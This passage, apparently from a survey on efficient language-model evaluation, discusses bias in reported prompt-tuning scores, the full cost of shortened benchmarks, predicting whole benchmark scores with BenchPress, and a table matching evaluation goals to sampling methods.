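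A test of SIREN on MMLU-Pro used 11 open models. For maths questions and prompts found by random search, the winning prompt's score was on average 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was about zero. Using the winning prompt's score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default in 23 of 44 cases, compared with two for SIREN.

This comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting. The weights are nearly equal: a candidate that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, and one that scores 30% gets 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and part of the 3.1 points may be how much better the winner really is than that average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they report for the other methods are partly due to this difference in what each method measures.

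A team that will use only the top candidate can choose it on one set of items and score it once on another. If the team samples at random, it can draw more items for the second set. A coreset usually has no second version, so the final score requires a new random sample or the full benchmark.

### Counting the whole cost

Ling and colleagues write the total cost of a shortened benchmark as the sum of the costs of building it, refreshing it and running it every time. The cost of each run includes any preliminary signals, checks and full evaluations that turn out to be necessary.

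These extra terms change the earlier example, in which a $24,000 response matrix paid for itself at the 34th new model. Suppose a fifth of the new models look so unusual that the team runs the full benchmark on them. The average saving per model falls from $720 to $576. If the team also adds five new source models in the first year, at $800 each, it breaks even at the 49th model. The team can reuse its full runs on the unusual models as new source data, which would lower this number.

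The 80-task coding subset required 63 full runs, since Zheng and colleagues ran each of the 21 combinations three times. Each use of the subset saves about three quarters of a full run, so it would take about 84 uses to save as much computation as those runs required. But they needed the runs for their main comparison, so the subset took little extra computation.

A smaller matrix takes fewer model calls to build but gives less accurate estimates. When Liu and colleagues halved the number of source models in DiagAnchor, the estimation gap grew by 20% to 26%, while weakness recovery fell by at most 2.6 points. A count of the target model's calls also omits other work and delays, such as computing embeddings or reasoning traces for every question, or waiting between the rounds of an adaptive method. Ling and colleagues therefore recommend reporting model calls, human reviews, calls to automatic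 judges and elapsed time separately.

### Predicting whole benchmarks

Skipping a benchmark entirely sometimes saves the most. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models share. Their tool, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores by giving each model and each benchmark an overall level and two factors, much as FAQ's factor model does for individual questions. It needs only published total scores, whereas most response matrices require results on every question.

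BenchPress reproduced models' public scores with a median error of 3.93 points when given their scores on GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. A cheaper set of five benchmarks gave 4.55 points. Both figures understate the method's error, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks on the same data and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. A stricter test used 27 newly released models and only data from before each release. With five known scores per new model, the median error was 4.83 points.

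For a model with a true score of 70%, a random sample of about 40 items has the same median error. Predicting the score instead of running those items saves almost nothing on a cheap multiple-choice benchmark. On an agent benchmark that costs $7.63 per task, it saves about $300 and the work of setting up the environment, and the saving multiplies across the 40 or more benchmarks in a typical release.

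But an evaluator can make a random sample more precise by adding items, which isn't possible with a prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can also reveal where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before, which a predicted score can't. Their matrix mixes results obtained with different prompts and settings, so BenchPress predicts a public score of that kind, not the result of a controlled test.

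### What each user needs

The table matches common uses to the result that has to survive and a reasonable way to get it.

| User | Result that must survive | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer following one model through training | Changes between checkpoints | The same subset each time, built from models of similar strength, and new items for the final choice |
| Company choosing between two models | Whether one is better by a margin that matters | Both on the same random items, with a valid stopping rule and "unresolved" as a possible answer |
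| Laboratory testing a new flagship model | The score of a model stronger than earlier ones | A random sample, corrected by predictions if past results exist |
| Developer looking for weak areas | Scores of separate groups | A quota for every group of interest, fixed in advance |
| Safety tester | The rate of rare failures | A much larger pool, with extra sampling where failures cluster |
| Team surveying many benchmarks | Rough scores | A few cheap benchmarks and predictions for the rest, with real runs wherever a decision is close |
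| Researcher comparing with published results | The exact full score | The full benchmark |
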